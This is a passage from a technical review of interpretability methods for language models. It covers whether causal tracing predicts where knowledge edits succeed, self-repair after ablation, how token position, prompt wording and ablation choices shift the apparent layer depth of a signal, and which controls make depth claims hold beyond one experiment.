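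For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, the choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default for this 28-layer model, tracing results and editing success were slightly negatively correlated (−0.13).

The 94.7% figure needs some caution because ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variation probably comes from its failure there, leaving little else for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points of the variation. It helped most when the editing task used the same noisy prompt as the tracing.

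They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model builds up across several others. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The same reasoning applies to confidence. Miao and Ungar's successful intervention at a relative depth of 0.75 shows that later layers respond to a change there, but the model may normally compute its confidence elsewhere.

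### Later tests of localization

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, generalized the objection. They used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B and steered them towards truthful answers. With ordinary steering vectors, steering these heads worked much better than steering randomly chosen ones, which looked like good evidence that the selected heads were special.

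The researchers then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, random sets often did as well as the selected heads, and both nearly matched fine-tuning the whole model. Of 24 randomly chosen heads tested one at a time, five matched full fine-tuning, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. Training an edit allows far more freedom than adding a difference in averages, so ordinary steering may still work better at some locations than others. But the result does show that success at one location is weak evidence unless it is compared with success at other locations, using edits suited to each.

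Results for other models and editing methods are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the correlation between tracing and editing success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where editing worked over a much wider range of layers. In *Behemoth* (2026), which used synthetic facts, tracing matched the best layers for ROME but not for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the final layers was equally effective and did less harm to the model's other knowledge.

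Localization can sometimes guide editing successfully, though each case needs its own test. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) combined tracing with tests on the weights to choose which MLPs to edit in models that process images and text. The chosen layers were important for making a model selectively forget one person.

### When later layers compensate

Ablation has a different weakness, self-repair, in which later layers compensate for what was removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using 1,209 factual prompts on a 32-layer Chinchilla model.

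The researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the answer's logit. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the layer is ablated, meaning its output is replaced with its output from another prompt. The total effect was often smaller than the direct effect, although it should usually be larger because ablating a layer also deprives later layers of its information. The total effect was smaller because later layers compensated. For example, when the attention part of layer 18 was ablated, the attention part of layer 20 contributed more than usual. Late MLPs that normally lower the answer's logit also lowered it less. These changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit when the ablated layer was in the middle of the model.

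Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. They defined it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token. Up to about 30% of it came from the final normalization, because removing a head tends to shorten the residual stream, and normalization then enlarges the remaining logits. Entropy neurons usually have the reverse effect.

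Two 2026 studies examined where the rest comes from. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured 0.97 logits of repair after ablating ten heads in GPT-2 XL, of which 0.51 came from larger contributions by later components. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue instead that the compensating components were already active. In four chat models with 7–9 billion parameters, one or two neurons carried just over half of the signal for judging a statement true or false. The researchers varied that signal gradually and measured how 81 other components responded. The response was nearly linear in 68 of them, and 52 of those pushed against the signal even in the intact model. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, which looks like repair. The 52 may not be typical, because the study tested only components linked to words for truth or falsity.

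### How single-layer ablation can mislead

An invented example shows how self-repair can change the apparent depth of a signal. Layer 12 normally adds 4 to the answer's logit. Layer 20 adds nothing while layer 12 is working and 3 when it isn't. Layer 26 always adds 1.5, and the other layers add 1 in total:

| Layers removed | Layer 12 adds | Layer 20 adds | Layer 26 adds | Final logit | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
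| None | 4 | 0 | 1.5 | 6.5 | – |
| 12 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 4 | 0 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 26 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 12 and 20 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

A researcher who removed one layer at a time would rank layer 26 as the largest contributor, although layer 12 contributes more than twice as much. Layer 20 would seem to do nothing. Only removing layers 12 and 20 together reveals the full contribution of that pathway. Layers near the output have fewer layers after them to compensate for their removal, so ablation can make a signal seem to come from later in the model than it does.

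Ahmad and colleagues' account would change the interpretation. Suppose layer 20 normally subtracts 3 and stops when layer 12 is removed. Removing layer 12 would again lower the logit by 1, but so would removing both layers. The small drop would then accurately measure layer 12's net contribution in the intact model. Telling the two cases apart requires ablating both layers together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this idea to find backups, searching for components whose removal matters more once another component has been removed.

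### Choices that move the apparent depth

Token position has a large effect on which layers appear to matter. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.2, restoring MLP outputs mattered most in layers 0–10 at the last token of the subject, and in later layers at the last token of the prompt. Editing the early layers badly damaged the model's general abilities, so the researchers edited middle layers instead. Zhao and colleagues' ablations at the last prompt token could not detect computation in earlier layers at the answer tokens.

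The wording of a prompt can also change the layer at which the peak appears. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris with three prompts. The peak was at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for a prompt about finding it in a city, and layer 20 for one calling it an iconic structure. Three prompts are too few to generalize from, but the differences are a reason not to rely on one template.

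Researchers also have to choose what replaces the activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on true statements and 4 on false ones. The neutral value is 5, but zero ablation sets the neuron to 0, five times as far below neutral as a false statement would. This reverses the signal on true statements and strengthens it on false ones. Ahmad and colleagues therefore treat each ablation as a dose that depends on the data. If the dose differs between layers, a curve of ablation effects against depth partly reflects those differences. Zero ablation also disturbs normalization more consistently than substituting a head's output from other text. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that the normalization's divisor shrank on every token they examined after zero ablation, but on 91% of tokens after the substitution.

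Patching several neighbouring layers at once makes effects easier to detect but harder to locate. If only layer 20 matters, every five-layer window centred on a layer from 18 to 22 will have an effect. The 12-layer windows in the attention-blocking experiment covered 19% of Gemma's depth, but they would cover 43% of a 28-layer model and so locate effects less precisely there.

Measuring the outcome at the logits tends to favour late layers, because reading a component's output through the unembedding matrix is less reliable the earlier the component is in the model. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier work found compensating components only in late layers.

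Using a separate validation set helps researchers avoid picking a layer that scored best by chance, but the layer they choose may still suit only one task. Miao and Ungar used a separate validation set, and their steering still had uneven effects on other datasets.

### Controls for a portable claim

For a claim about depth to apply beyond one experiment, it needs controls for these problems. Several of the confidence studies used some of them:

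- An equally large but unrelated change tests for general disruption. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) did this for ablations in a vision model, keeping the size and position of each change but removing its link to what the block had computed. Among the confidence studies, Ji and colleagues used random vectors, and Kumaran and colleagues used a control token.
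- Testing several positions as well as several layers can separate where a signal forms from where the model uses it. Kumaran and colleagues did this most thoroughly.
- Joint ablation checks for backups. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* used it on two token positions, and Zhao and colleagues on their top components.
- A second, unrelated output shows whether a layer matters for confidence in particular. Zhao and colleagues used the logit of the factual answer.
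- Separate data for building a steering vector and testing it guards against circular results. In the abstention experiments, Kumaran and colleagues took the vector from different questions and balanced which answer options the model had chosen. In Gemma 4, Kumaran built the vector at the token after the answer and applied it at the last token of a later prompt, so the vector could not simply contain the decision itself.
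- Repeating the whole procedure in another model tests whether the depth carries over. Kumaran and colleagues did this in Qwen 2.5 7B, and Joshi and colleagues in three models besides Phi-2.
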